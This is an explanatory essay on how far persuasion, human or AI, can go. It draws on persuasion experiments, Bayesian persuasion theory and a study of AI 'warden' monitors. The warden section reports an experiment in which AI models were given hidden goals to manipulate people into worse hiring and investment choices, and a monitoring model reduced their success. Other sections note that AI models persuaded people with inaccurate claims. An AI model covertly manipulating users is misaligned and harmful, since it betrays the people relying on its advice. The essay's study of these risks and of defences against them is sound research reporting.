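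How far this lowers the ceiling depends on how often people use it, and there is little experimental evidence on that. Participants in the studies by Hackenburg and colleagues could leave after the second turn, but they had volunteered and were earning about £12 an hour. The researchers acknowledge that people who would never sign up for such conversations might respond differently.

There are also reasons to think people will often stay. A persuader can learn to be more interesting or useful, and many people already seek out conversations with AI models. Distrust may also have less effect than one would expect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as written by AI did not make them less persuasive.

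### Where the listener starts

A chess game starts from a nearly equal position, and the players in a match alternate who moves first, so the result depends almost entirely on how they play. A persuader's listeners already have opinions, loyalties and interests, and someone who has voted for the same party for forty years is unlikely to switch after one conversation. Gietelink Oldenziel thinks that much of what people call political genius is the right person turning up at the right moment. He says that beyond a fairly low level of competence, salespeople succeed mostly by finding the right customers and making many attempts.

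Card players have a similar problem, because a good hand can make a poor player look skilful. In duplicate bridge, organisers solve this by giving every table the same cards and comparing how different players do with them. Random assignment serves much the same purpose in an experiment on persuasion.

This makes the comparison between persuaders fair, but a bad hand limits even the best player in the world. How large an effect anyone can have therefore depends most on the listener's starting opinion. If the listener is perfectly rational, there is even a mathematical limit on how far a persuader can move them.

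Choosing whom to talk to is also a skill, and possibly a deep one. A salesman who is very good at it may sell a lot of cars without changing anyone's mind, by finding people who already want one.

### Limits on what words can do

Another argument for a low ceiling is that intelligence helps in choosing among the available moves but can't add to them. A chess program far better than any human would still lose to a mediocre player if it had only half its pieces. A persuader who can send only 500 words of text may be in a similar position, because the format limits both what they can learn about the listener and what they can do. The economist Bryan Caplan, for example, is confident that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself.

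The same persuader could easily convince someone that 2 + 2 = 4, so a great deal depends on the request. It is useful to separate several levels of ability that people might mean by superhuman persuasion, or fall short of it:

1. **Below human.** The AI can explain a well-supported idea convincingly, but is less persuasive in general than a friend or a decent salesman.
2. **Ordinary human.** It does as well as a family member who really wants something, or the best salesman at a local car dealership.
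3. **Charismatic leader.** It matches the most persuasive people in history, and can get some people to devote their lives to a cause.
4. **Hypnotic.** It has a much stronger effect than any human. It might do this by being a charismatic leader to millions of people at once, with a different message for each (4a), or by making individuals do things they would never normally do, through methods that seem uncanny (4b).
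5. **Complete control.** It can make someone perform any action their body is capable of, using only words or sounds.

A sceptic can accept level 4a and still think that 4b and 5 are out of reach. Humans have apparently reached level 3, although their circumstances may explain much of their success. Rasputin, for example, influenced the Russian royal family largely because they believed he could heal their son. An AI at level 3 would mainly need access to many people to reach 4a. Even at 4a, tailoring messages to each person may add little if about a hundred types of message already suit nearly everyone.

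Level 5 would require the persuader to work out the state of someone's brain from a conversation and then alter it precisely through what they see or hear. Something like this is possible with artificial neural networks, where a tiny change to an input can produce an output an attacker has chosen. But the attacker usually finds that change by studying the network's internal numbers, and nobody has those for a human brain.

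The argument is strong against level 5 and much weaker against the lower levels. It concerns how large any effect could be, whether the persuader is a human or a machine, and doesn't show that the best humans already make full use of the words they have. The comparison with missing chess pieces also assumes a fixed number of pieces, whereas a persuader may get more time, more words, or the use of pictures and sound. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to human message lengths and speeds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. How much a persuader can communicate clearly matters, and an AI can often communicate more than a person can.

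### How people guard against being misled

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than we tend to think. His argument is partly evolutionary. If believing others had regularly harmed listeners, they would have stopped listening, and human communication would have collapsed. People must therefore have some way of sorting good information from bad, which Mercier and other researchers call *epistemic vigilance*. People compare what they hear with what they already believe, examine the reasons given for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. When they can't check a claim, they tend to keep their existing view. On this account, propaganda works mostly when people are already inclined to accept its message.

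If Mercier is right, the ceiling is low for persuaders who have neither good reasons nor the listener's trust. Extra intelligence would help them find good reasons if any exist, but would help much less with a bad case.

The findings of Hackenburg and colleagues fit this account poorly. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people felt that they had learned as much from the inaccurate ones. A defender of Mercier could reply that the listeners had little reason to be careful. Being wrong about a policy in a survey has almost no consequences, and most people would look harder at a claim that might lose them their savings. Narayanan and Kapoor restricted their prediction to acts against a person's own interests for the same reason. The experiments measured opinions, so they don't settle whether people can be persuaded to act that way.

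### The evolutionary argument

Evolution may have raised human persuasion close to its limit as well. Steve Newman (2025), a software entrepreneur, explains in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* why machines overtook us so easily at multiplication. Multiplication isn't inherently hard, but our brains did not evolve to do it, and we manage only by using a vast amount of machinery on the tiny job of handling one digit at a time.

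Persuasion looks like the opposite of chess. Our ancestors had to win allies and partners by talking to them, and those who did it well probably had more children. If selection has been improving this ability for hundreds of thousands of years, there may be little left to improve. Humans would then be similar in skill and close to the ceiling.

This argument has two main problems. First, selection also improved listeners, and persuaders and listeners can both keep getting better at dealing with each other without either being close to the best possible performance. Second, selection can only modify existing bodies. It has been improving our ability to run for even longer than our ability to talk, yet a sprinter can't keep up with a motorcycle. Human persuaders have to think of each sentence as they go, using whatever facts they remember, and a machine may not share those limits.

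The argument also applies best to the conditions in which people evolved, when they talked face to face and mostly with people they knew. AI models have already beaten expert humans at persuading strangers by text, so humans were not at the ceiling there. Humans may be much closer to it in a conversation between old friends.

### Arguments for a high ceiling

Those who expect a high ceiling often point out that people's preferences are *incoherent*, meaning that they conflict with one another. If someone would pay a pound to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for juice, and a third to swap juice for tea, a trader could repeat these swaps until that person ran out of money. Few people are that inconsistent, but many value both privacy and security, and may support or oppose a new surveillance law depending on which they have just been thinking about. A persuader who could see all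 of someone's conflicting commitments could try many ways of changing their mind.

No human persuader sees all of these conflicts, which suggests that there is room for more skilled persuaders. But the next persuader can appeal to the other side of the same conflict, so the changes might be large and still not last long.

A persuader would need to know the listener well to do this, and many people have left years of messages and posts online. An AI that had read them all might know things about a person that their friends don't. One guess is that this would put the ceiling above people's own ability to talk themselves into things. The evidence for this is weak so far. In the experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues, giving the AI a short personality profile brought no clear benefit, although a short profile contains far less information than a person's whole correspondence.

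Another argument is that general intelligence correlates with success in almost every field, even among the most successful people. If so, most fields reward extra intelligence, and persuasion is probably one of them. Gietelink Oldenziel replies that the correlation is only moderate and varies between fields. He expects the returns to intelligence to shrink quickly where outcomes are hard to predict. The argument also relies on differences among humans to infer how much room for improvement remains. Cleverer four-year-olds are probably better at tic-tac-toe, but this doesn't mean a genius could beat a competent adult.

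The argument from combined strengths is more direct. An AI that could imitate every gifted salesman, politician and cult leader would be superhuman at persuasion without inventing any new technique, because it would have no gaps in its skills.

The strength of this argument depends on how much the experts' audiences overlap. Suppose ten persuaders can each win over 20% of the population. If their audiences are independent, the chance that someone resists all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the combined persuader could win over 89%. If all ten appeal to the same gullible fifth, the combined persuader would still win over only 20%.

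Even in the favourable case, the combined persuader has to know which approach to use. One that picks at random succeeds with only 20% of people on the first attempt, and a listener who has just seen it act as a stern prophet may not trust it as a warm friend. The small spread that Hackenburg and colleagues found doesn't settle whether different persuaders succeed with different people, because ten persuaders with the same average effect could persuade very different people or the same ones.

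### Giving the listener an adviser

Both players can improve in chess, and listeners might also improve or get help, but most arguments about the ceiling of persuasion treat the listener as fixed. Wachowiak and colleagues tested one form of help, a second AI model called a *warden*. It reads the listener's conversation with the first model as it happens and privately warns the listener when it suspects manipulation. The warden can't block the first model's messages or see its private reasoning, and the listener is free to ignore the warnings.

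The researchers recruited 120 people online. Each made four decisions after talking to an AI model:

- which of two candidates to hire;
- whether to give a coding assistant access to their files;
- which of two business strategies to present to a board;
- which of three funds to invest in.

In two of the four conversations, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate or choose a fund that earned the broker a high fee. It achieved this goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one.

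The 35-point drop is more informative than the first figure because some people might have made the same choice anyway. The drop was largest for the investment (45 points) and smallest for the hiring decision (19 points), where it could have been due to chance.

The warden was a weaker model than the one it was watching. The researchers explored this further in simulations, with AI models playing the listener in 14 situations. The manipulator succeeded 34.7% of the time with no warden and 13.5% with a warden no more capable than the listener. A warden as capable as the manipulator reduced this only a little further, to 10.8%. Telling the listener to be suspicious also worked fairly well, though several wardens did better. Most of the benefit came from having some defence at all, which is closer to tic-tac-toe than to chess. AI models are imperfect substitutes for human listeners, so the pattern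 may not hold for people.

Wardens also made people more wary of honest advice. When the AI had no hidden goal, people with a warden made the appropriate decision 8.6 points less often. In the hiring task, the warden tended to mistake ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the choice. Some of the caution was sensible, since people who refused the coding assistant access to a whole folder often offered to upload only the files it needed.

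These false alarms show why complete distrust is a poor defence. It would protect people from manipulation, but it would also stop them learning from others. The false alarms also show that a warden can itself persuade people, who may follow it even when it is wrong. Participants rated their trust in it at an average of 3.9 out of 5.

The manipulating model did not receive the warnings and could not practise against a warden. The experiment therefore tested only the first round of what could become a longer contest, in which each side learns to answer the other.

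## How far a rational listener can be moved

Economists have proved that such a limit exists. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed that a persuader can gain from influencing a listener who reasons perfectly and knows he is trying to influence her, and they calculated how much he can gain. Their listener is *Bayesian*, which means she holds beliefs as probabilities and revises them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for taking account of new evidence. Her belief before she hears anything is her *prior*.

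### The prosecutor and the judge

Their main example is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible, whether or not the defendants are guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, so she convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for instance which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must report the full outcome honestly. Economists call this way of producing evidence a *signal*.

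Suppose there are 100 defendants, 30 of them guilty.

- If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent.
- If his investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts the 30 guilty defendants.
- If it returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant, and for each innocent one with probability 3/7, she hears "guilty" about 60 times. Half of those 60 defendants are guilty, so each is 50% likely to be, and she convicts them all.

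The third signal is the best possible one for the prosecutor. The judge knows that he designed it to get convictions, and she reasons correctly. But she gains nothing from it, because she reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, just as she would by acquitting everyone.

The prosecutor can't do better because a Bayesian listener's beliefs, averaged over all the messages she might hear, must equal her prior. If the judge expected the evidence to make her more confident of guilt on average, she should already have raised her estimate (Little 2023, *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*). In the example, she ends at 50% in six cases out of ten and at 0% in the other four, which averages to 30%. She convicts only when her belief is at least 50%, and the average must stay at 30%, so the judge can convict at most 30/50, or 60%, of the defendants.

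The same reasoning applies to any choice between two actions when the listener's prior is below her threshold for doing what the persuader wants:

highest chance of success = prior / threshold

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) gives an example in which a product is equally likely to be good or bad. The seller's best signal has a two-thirds chance of leaving the customer 75% confident that the product is good, and a one-third chance of leaving the customer certain that it is bad. This matches the formula, since 0.5/0.75 is two-thirds.

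The formula also gives the most a persuader can gain over full disclosure. If he revealed everything, he would succeed exactly when the facts were on his side, so his success rate would equal the prior. The best signal divides that rate by the listener's threshold, so he gains very little when the listener demands near-certainty. If a judge convicts at 50%, the best signal doubles the number of convictions. If the judge convicts only at 90%, it raises the conviction rate from 30% to 33%.

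More time wouldn't help a persuader either, because a single signal can have any effect on a Bayesian listener that a series of messages can (Azrieli and Das, 2025, *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*).

A positive average effect in a persuasion experiment doesn't show that the listeners were irrational. The rule about averages applies across all the ways the facts might turn out, but an experiment about a particular policy has only one set of facts. Hackenburg and colleagues also let the debaters choose the stances they expected to argue most persuasively. If the best arguments favoured those stances, rational listeners who hadn't heard those arguments before could all have moved the same way.

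### When the persuader can say anything

The proof assumes that the prosecutor commits to a signal in advance and can't hide or alter the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to cases where this is roughly true. American prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals consider only clinical trials that researchers registered before enrolling anyone.

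Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no form of communication between the same two people gives the persuader a larger gain than commitment does, so the ceiling without commitment can be lower but never higher. Little proves that a speaker can't persuade a rational listener at all if he always wants the same thing and can say anything without penalty. If some message worked, he would send it whatever the truth was, so she would learn nothing from it. A salesman's promise that the customer won't regret the purchase is an example.

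Little describes several ways around the problem. The persuader may share some of the listener's goals, care about his reputation, or send messages that are hard to fake or that the listener can check. According to Kamenica (2019), a persuader who publicly chooses how much to learn and then reveals only what he likes can achieve the same outcomes as one with full commitment, as long as the listener can verify what he reveals. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* shows that the persuader can also reach the ceiling if the listener has a suitable way to punish him.

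*Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) finds that commitment is valuable exactly when the best signal involves chance, as the prosecutor's 3/7 does. Few real persuaders commit to such a signal. According to Little, models with commitment are poorly suited to explaining most research findings on campaigns, partisan media and lobbying. The formula therefore probably overstates how far most political persuasion can move rational listeners.

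### When the listener starts from the wrong place

The judge's prior also has to be correct. Suppose she believes that 30% of defendants are guilty when only 10% are. Out of 100 defendants, the same signal returns "guilty" for all 10 who are guilty and about 39 of the 90 who are innocent. She convicts about 49, although with the correct prior she would have convicted at most 20.

The opposite mistake, underestimating how many defendants are guilty, hurts the prosecutor. If 60% are guilty but the judge believes only 30% are, she convicts 77%. Had she known the true figure, she would have convicted everyone without hearing any evidence. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) finds the same pattern when the persuader and listener care about different but connected issues. The listener's naivety helps the persuader when it makes her overestimate how often they would want the same action, and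 hurts him when it makes her underestimate it.

A persuader can also be wrong about the listener's prior. If the judge's prior were 25%, a "guilty" report from the signal designed for 30% would raise her belief only to 44%, and the prosecutor would get no convictions. Kosterina (2022), in *Persuasion with unknown beliefs*, finds that a persuader who doesn't know the listener's prior has to hedge. An AI that had read years of someone's messages might not need to. That could be a large advantage over other persuaders, but with a rational listener it would only bring the AI closer to the ceiling.

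Kamenica and Gentzkow also rule out payments and anything else that changes what the listener wants. If the prosecutor could convince the judge that freeing a guilty man is much worse than jailing an innocent one, the judge's threshold for conviction might fall from 50% to 30%, and she would convict everyone. Much real persuasion concerns what people should care about, and the theorem sets no limit on that.

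### Listeners who react too little or don't pay attention

People often revise their beliefs incorrectly, but this doesn't always make them easier to persuade. De Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, point out that the hardest listener to persuade is one who never changes her mind, and the easiest is one who adopts any belief the persuader suggests. They prove that no error in a large class between these extremes makes a listener always easier or always harder to persuade than a Bayesian.

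One common error is to react too little to evidence. Azrieli and Das consider a judge with a prior of 25% who moves only halfway to the belief the evidence justifies. A judge who reasoned correctly would convict up to 50% of the time. To bring this judge's belief to the 50% needed to convict, the prosecutor needs evidence that would bring a correct reasoner to 75%, so with a single signal he gets convictions only a third of the time.

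But because this judge never quite rules anything out, she still thinks guilt is 12.5% likely after seeing evidence that proves innocence. The prosecutor can therefore try again with more evidence, and sometimes succeeds. Azrieli and Das prove that repeated signals raise the conviction rate above a third but never above 62.5%. They don't calculate the exact maximum, so it is unclear whether a patient prosecutor could get more convictions from her than from a judge who reasoned correctly. Even so, *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) shows that a listener with a linear bias does at least as well on average as she would have without hearing the persuader.

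In some of the models that de Clippel and Zhang describe, the listener is inattentive. She reasons correctly but decides how much information is worth the effort of taking in. Her beliefs must still average to her prior, so inattention can lower the ceiling but can't raise it. The prosecutor's best signal gave the judge no more correct verdicts than acquitting everyone, so if listening takes any effort, she won't listen. Suppose she will listen only if it brings her at least five more correct verdicts in a hundred. The signal can then lead her to convict at most 25 innocent people instead of 30, and the ceiling drops from 60% to 55%.

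### A listener who takes arguments at face value

The ceiling rises much further if the listener forgets that the persuader has chosen what to tell her. Suppose she starts at 30%, which is odds of 3 to 7, and each claim she hears multiplies the odds by 1.1. After n claims:

odds = (3/7) × 1.1^n

Nine claims are enough to take her just past 50%, twelve take her to about 57%, and 37 to about 94%. This would be reasonable if the claims were independent pieces of evidence that reached her by chance. But a persuader leaves out the claims that point the other way, and he may be able to find 37 favourable ones even if his conclusion is false. A rational listener would take that into account. If the judge didn't, the prosecutor could get every defendant convicted, and the ceiling would be 100%.

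Real listeners respond much less strongly than this. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI models made about 12 claims per conversation when held to human message lengths and speeds and about 37 without those limits, but the conversations with more claims were only 4.2 points more persuasive. The naive listener would have moved by 36 points. The two figures measure different things, because a rating of 60 for agreement with a policy doesn't mean that someone is 60% sure of a fact. But if the scale were a probability, each extra claim would multiply the odds by only about 1.007 near the middle of the scale. People may discount what a persuader tells them, or several claims may make much the same point. People's opinions about a policy may also depend on values that facts don't affect.

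A listener can reach a badly wrong conclusion even if she judges each message correctly. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, study someone who knows how reliable each of her sources is but assumes they are independent. If one persuader controls all her sources, and there are enough of them, he can lead her to almost any belief.

They illustrate this with a question that has two equally likely answers and a persuader who wants the listener to be at least two-thirds sure of the wrong one. With one source, the best he can do is to make it right two-thirds of the time, so he fools her in the remaining third of cases. With three sources, he can do better:

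1. Half the time, all three sources give the right answer.
2. The other half of the time, one gives the right answer and two give the wrong one.
3. Each source is still right two-thirds of the time, so the listener has no reason to distrust any of them.
4. When they disagree, she lets one source on each side cancel out and trusts the remaining one, which is wrong.

The persuader now fools the listener half the time. Anyone who knew how he had arranged the sources would always get the right answer, because the majority is wrong whenever the sources disagree. With ten sources he can fool her two-thirds of the time, and the proportion approaches 100% as he adds more. Levy and colleagues describe this as a worst case, since the listener suspects no connection between the sources and the persuader can use as many as he needs. Social media makes this case somewhat less far-fetched, because one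 organisation can run many accounts that look independent.

In *Strategic Interpretations*, by Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen, the persuader can also influence how the listener understands his messages. According to de Clippel and Zhang, this sometimes lets him persuade her completely.

### Persuaders who work against each other

Most of this theory has only one persuader, but trials also have a defence lawyer. The prosecutor's best signal leaves the judge exactly 50% sure of guilt, so the defence needs only a little evidence to make her acquit. The prosecutor can then respond with more evidence. If both sides can always order another test, neither has a reason to stop until the judge knows the truth and convicts only the 30 guilty defendants. When the listener is rational, competition between able persuaders can therefore remove any advantage a persuader could gain over honest disclosure.

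A naive listener is much less protected. If one side makes 37 claims and the other makes 12 equally strong ones, the difference of 25 moves her belief from 30% to about 82%. The side that can produce more claims wins, and each side can gain by producing still more, so the outcome depends on how the persuaders compare, as in chess.

Competition may also affect some listeners more than others. *Polarized extremes and the confused centre* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2021) models rival political campaigns addressing voters who don't realise that different messages may be connected. The campaigns can manipulate these voters even though they judge each message correctly on its own, and competition makes voters at the extremes more polarised.

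In theory, therefore, persuasion has a ceiling when the listener knows the persuader's methods, reasons correctly and has fixed aims. If listeners take claims at face value or miss the connections between them, theory sets no limit short of complete success. Real people fit neither description well. The listeners in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were poor at noticing false claims, as a naive listener would be, but many extra claims moved them only slightly. How far anyone could surpass the best human persuaders depends on how people actually listen, which only experiments can show.

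## Experiments on how much human persuaders differ

In a set of studies, Hackenburg and colleagues gave nearly 300 people much the same task and measured how much they changed their listeners' views. These studies are the closest substitute for chess-style ratings, which nobody keeps for persuaders.

In three of the four studies, persuaders tried to win a stranger over to one of ten stances on British policy in a text conversation of about 14 minutes. The listeners weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The persuaders had to write every message on the spot, because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting and the software blocked typing while they waited for a reply. This kept out text written by AI, but it probably also reduced the advantage of being well prepared.

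### Five groups of persuaders

The least expert persuaders were 132 British people from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The researchers call them "random laypeople".

Before the first study, the researchers had also searched the same population for unusually persuasive people. Forecasting tournaments had identified "superforecasters", who consistently beat their peers, and persuasion might have an equivalent. The researchers ran a four-round tournament over three weeks, in which 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations with a separate pool of 2,634 listeners. After each round, they estimated how persuasive each contestant had been and advanced the best. They invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment, and 87 took part as "selected laypeople".

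The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international debating competition. Four were world champions and 11 were continental champions. 43 of the debaters later returned for coaching and a second attempt. The last group was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Group | Pay | Preparation | Effect in points (95% interval) |
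|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | £140 an hour; prizes | 7 days' notice | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) |
| Selected laypeople | £24 an hour; prizes; about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice; about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) |
| Elite debaters | £30 an hour; prizes; about £8.50 per conversation | 21 days' notice; about 8 hours of paid research; about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) |
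| Coached elite debaters | £30 an hour; prizes; about £10 per conversation | About 6 weeks' notice; about 16 hours of paid preparation; about 25 earlier conversations; coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) |

The prizes ranged from £1,000 for the best persuader in a group to £250 for the fourth best. The payment per conversation depended on how the persuader's effect compared with an AI model's.

The coached debaters moved their listeners about twice as far as the random laypeople. Some of that gap must be skill, but the groups also differed in pay, practice and how early they learned the topic, and the experiment can't separate these effects. A layperson paid £12 an hour who learns the topic a minute before the conversation has little reason to try hard and little to say. The debaters had also chosen their stances, and every other group had to argue the same ones.

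These differences didn't last. By the follow-up survey, the average effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

### What champions and veterans gained

On this task, the elite debaters, whom competitions rank much as chess ranks its players, moved their listeners only 1.1 points further than the selected laypeople, who were members of the public with experience of about 13 conversations. The gap could be due to chance, since the two intervals overlap for most of their length.

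One explanation is that debating competitions reward something other than persuasion, since a judge can decide that one side argued better and still disagree with it. But winning a debate and persuading people are probably related. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) set 20 experienced debaters against a language model in 100 written debates, each rated by five people. The raters' own opinions tended to shift towards the side they thought had won.

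Belluzzo and colleagues also ranked all 21 debaters by average score. Five humans finished above the model and 15 below it. But if the humans shared the debates equally, each argued only five times, so the ranking could easily change in a repeat of the experiment and may not reflect differences in skill.

The canvassers did about as well as the selected laypeople, even though they had held about 10,000 conversations. In chess, someone who had played 10,000 games would easily beat almost anyone who had played 13.

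But their experience was in raising money, and arguing about policy by text may have been nearly as new to them as to anyone else. In the fourth study, they raised money for Save the Children, a charity their firm had worked for over seven years. Listeners who talked to them gave 6.6p more of a £1 bonus than the control group. No other group of humans tried this task, so it is unclear whether their experience helped.

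### How noisy a single conversation is

Comparing groups is fairly easy because each group held about a thousand conversations. Comparing individuals is much harder, and how hard depends on the conversation noise, σ.

It is possible to estimate σ from the published intervals. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the debaters before and after coaching, the 95% interval for the difference was 3.0 points wide. Such an interval spans about 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error was about 0.77. There were 1,030 conversations before coaching and 1,081 after it. If each conversation is an independent measurement, then:

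standard error = σ × √(1/1030 + 1/1081)

This gives a σ of about 18 points. The same calculation for the coached debaters and an AI limited to human speeds and message lengths gives about 21. Both estimates are approximate, partly because some listeners took part several times, but 20 is a reasonable round figure.

A σ of 20 is much larger than the differences between persuaders. Two listeners who start with the same opinion and talk to equally good persuaders will end up more than 20 points apart on average, while the gap between a random layperson and a coached debater is 5 points.

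### Why no individual stood out

If the pooled spread of about 0.7 points is right, the best of 56 debaters would be only about 1.6 points better than the average one. The estimated spread for the elite debaters alone was exactly zero.

The statistical model calculates how much the debaters' raw averages would vary through noise alone, and attributes only the variation beyond that to differences between the debaters. If there is none, the estimated spread is zero, which does not necessarily mean that all 56 debaters were equally persuasive.

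Each debater held about 18 conversations, so the standard error of one debater's average was large, at about 20/√18, or 4.7 points. Even if all 56 debaters were equally good, the luckiest would appear to move listeners by about 19 points, and the unluckiest by about 2 points the wrong way.

Real differences are hard to detect amid that much chance variation. If the debaters' true effects had a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard deviation of their raw averages would rise only from 4.7 to 5.1, and the model would still estimate a spread of zero about one time in five. With a true standard deviation of 3 points, it would do so about one time in 20. The result is therefore good evidence against a spread much above 3 points among elite debaters, but weak evidence against a spread of 2.

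The pooled spread for the four groups in the first two studies is estimated at 0.7 points, and a similar calculation puts its upper limit at roughly 2 points. The spread may also differ between groups. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, a new persuader drawn from the selected laypeople would have a 0.09% chance of beating the average AI model. If that group's effects follow a bell curve centred on 7.2 points, this chance implies a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, three times the pooled estimate.

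The noise also explains why the best individual score was only 9.9 points. The noisier the data, the more the model moves each score towards the group average. With a spread of 0.7 points and about 25 conversations each, it keeps only about 3% of the difference between a coached debater's raw average and the group's, so a debater who did 7 points better than her group would score only 0.2 points above it. The 9.9 is therefore little more than the coached debaters' average of 9.7, and is almost no evidence of how good the best of them was. If the true spread were 2 points, the best of the 43 would probably be at about 14, level with the average AI model.

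Finding that person would take a lot of work, because measuring one persuader's effect with a standard error of 0.7 points requires about 800 conversations, or nearly 200 hours of talking. The canvassers held the most conversations, about 51 each, which gives a standard error of 2.8 points.

The elite debaters had also all come through years of competition, so, like National Football League teams, they probably differed less in skill than a wider group would. Even if they differed little from one another, there could still be many levels of skill below theirs.

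### Did the tournament find talent?

The selected laypeople beat the random ones by 2.5 points, which is hard to reconcile with a standard deviation of 0.7 points in ordinary people's effects. With that standard deviation, the best tenth would average only 1.2 points above the mean, even if the tournament had identified them perfectly.

Selection can't account for the group's whole 2.5-point advantage. Contestants averaged about eight conversations each, so each contestant's score had a standard error of about 7 points, and luck largely decided who advanced. Even allowing for the survivors' extra conversations, selection from contestants with a spread of 0.7 points should have produced a group only 0.1 to 0.2 points better than average. Producing the full 2.5 points would require a spread of around 3 points.

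Most of the gain may instead have come from practice, four days' notice and much better pay. A group of random laypeople given the same advantages would have shown whether it did, but there wasn't one. With σ at 20, the gap could also be anywhere from about 1 to 4 points.

Evidence that persuaders keep their skill from one contest to the next would help to choose between these explanations, and online debates provide a little. *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion* (2020) cites a 2019 study in which a debater's skill, estimated from the text of earlier debates, helped to predict whether they would convince the audience. Pure luck wouldn't carry over between debates. But being able to predict who will win doesn't show that the differences between debaters are large.

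### What coaching changed

Board-game players improved after studying programs that were better than any human, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out. The researchers built the debaters a tool for doing the same with the AI that had beaten them. Over two four-hour sessions, each debater could:

- practise against the AI and read the instructions it had been given;
- reread their own conversations from the first study, marked with how far each listener had moved;
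- pick any point in one of those conversations and see what the AI would have written there.

The debaters then tried again, on the same issues and with the same incentives. They had clearly learned something from the AI. Their messages were 19% longer, and they made 54% more claims that someone could fact-check, which works out as an increase from about three per conversation to about four and a half. But their effect on listeners rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the gain wasn't statistically significant. (The averages in the table differ by 1.4 points, but 1.0 is the researchers' direct estimate of the change.)

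The result is compatible with no improvement, but also with a gain of 2.5 points, which would be more than twice the gap between the elite debaters and the selected laypeople, and a lot for eight hours' work. Even if the gain were real, coaching might not be the cause, because the debaters had also had more practice by then, and there was no comparison group of debaters who came back without coaching.

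The feedback was also less useful than it sounds, because the number the tool gave debaters after each conversation was mostly noise, with a σ of 20. A debater who moved one listener by 25 points and the next by 5 would have very little basis for concluding that the first approach was better.

If one approach moves listeners 2 points further than another, a debater would need to try each in about 90 conversations to have a 75% chance of picking the better one. The debaters had only about 20 conversations to look back on. Copying the AI was probably the better strategy, but people can't type as fast as it can.

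### Strangers at a keyboard

Every persuader in these studies was a stranger typing to someone they would probably never hear from again. The studies therefore could not test many of the things that might make one person more persuasive than another in ordinary life, such as a good voice, a reputation or a long friendship. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested, and that messages from someone the recipient already knows can be unusually effective.

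It is unclear how much difference a voice and a face would make. Earlier field experiments found that canvassers talking to people in person could change political attitudes durably, whereas the human effects here had vanished within months. But the researchers cite one study in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and another in which skilled, non-judgmental listening during video calls added nothing. Charisma may matter less than people think, or it may depend on things that are missing from video calls with strangers as well as from text.

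The format also held all the humans to roughly the same pace, because they had to type their messages and could not paste in prepared text. If persuasion by text depends largely on how much a person can say in 14 minutes, persuaders who type at similar speeds will get similar results, even if they differ greatly in other ways. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims helped to predict which human persuaders did better.

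### Which people persuade best in writing

Other researchers have compared individual persuaders using written arguments, which makes it much easier to collect responses. Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive?* (2025) describes an experiment by the political scientist Martin Naunov and two colleagues. More than 400 Americans wrote arguments about immigration, climate and transgender rights for someone who disagreed with them, and had an incentive to be convincing. More than 3,000 others rated their views from 0 to 10, read a randomly chosen opposing argument, and rated their views again.

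About 30% of the attempts succeeded. About 11% backfired, a rate the researchers couldn't distinguish from measurement error. If error is equally likely to move an answer in either direction, it may also account for about 11 percentage points of the successes, and the true success rate could be nearer 20%.

There were just over 9,000 responses, or about 22 per writer, so individual scores were probably noisy here as well. Comparing kinds of writers is more informative because it averages over many people. According to Northwestern University, the best persuaders could see the issue from the other person's side, told personal stories and looked for common ground. Those who stressed their own political knowledge did worst, and bombarding readers with facts didn't work.

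Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, found that human conversations were no more persuasive when the persuader reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts, which was the case in 71% of them. The topics may explain the disagreement. People often treat their views on immigration or transgender rights as part of who they are, and facts from an opponent can feel like an attack. Expert debaters had picked the ten British stances because they expected to argue them well. If the best approach changes with the topic, persuaders' ranks may change too, and a single ranking would describe their skill poorly.

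Columbia University describes a related online study in which 3,131 people rated how persuasive they expected Democrats' and Republicans' written arguments to be to various kinds of Americans. They gave higher ratings to arguments by women, liberal Democrats, people without strong party loyalties, and people who recognised that they might be wrong. However, nobody measured whether the arguments changed anyone's mind.

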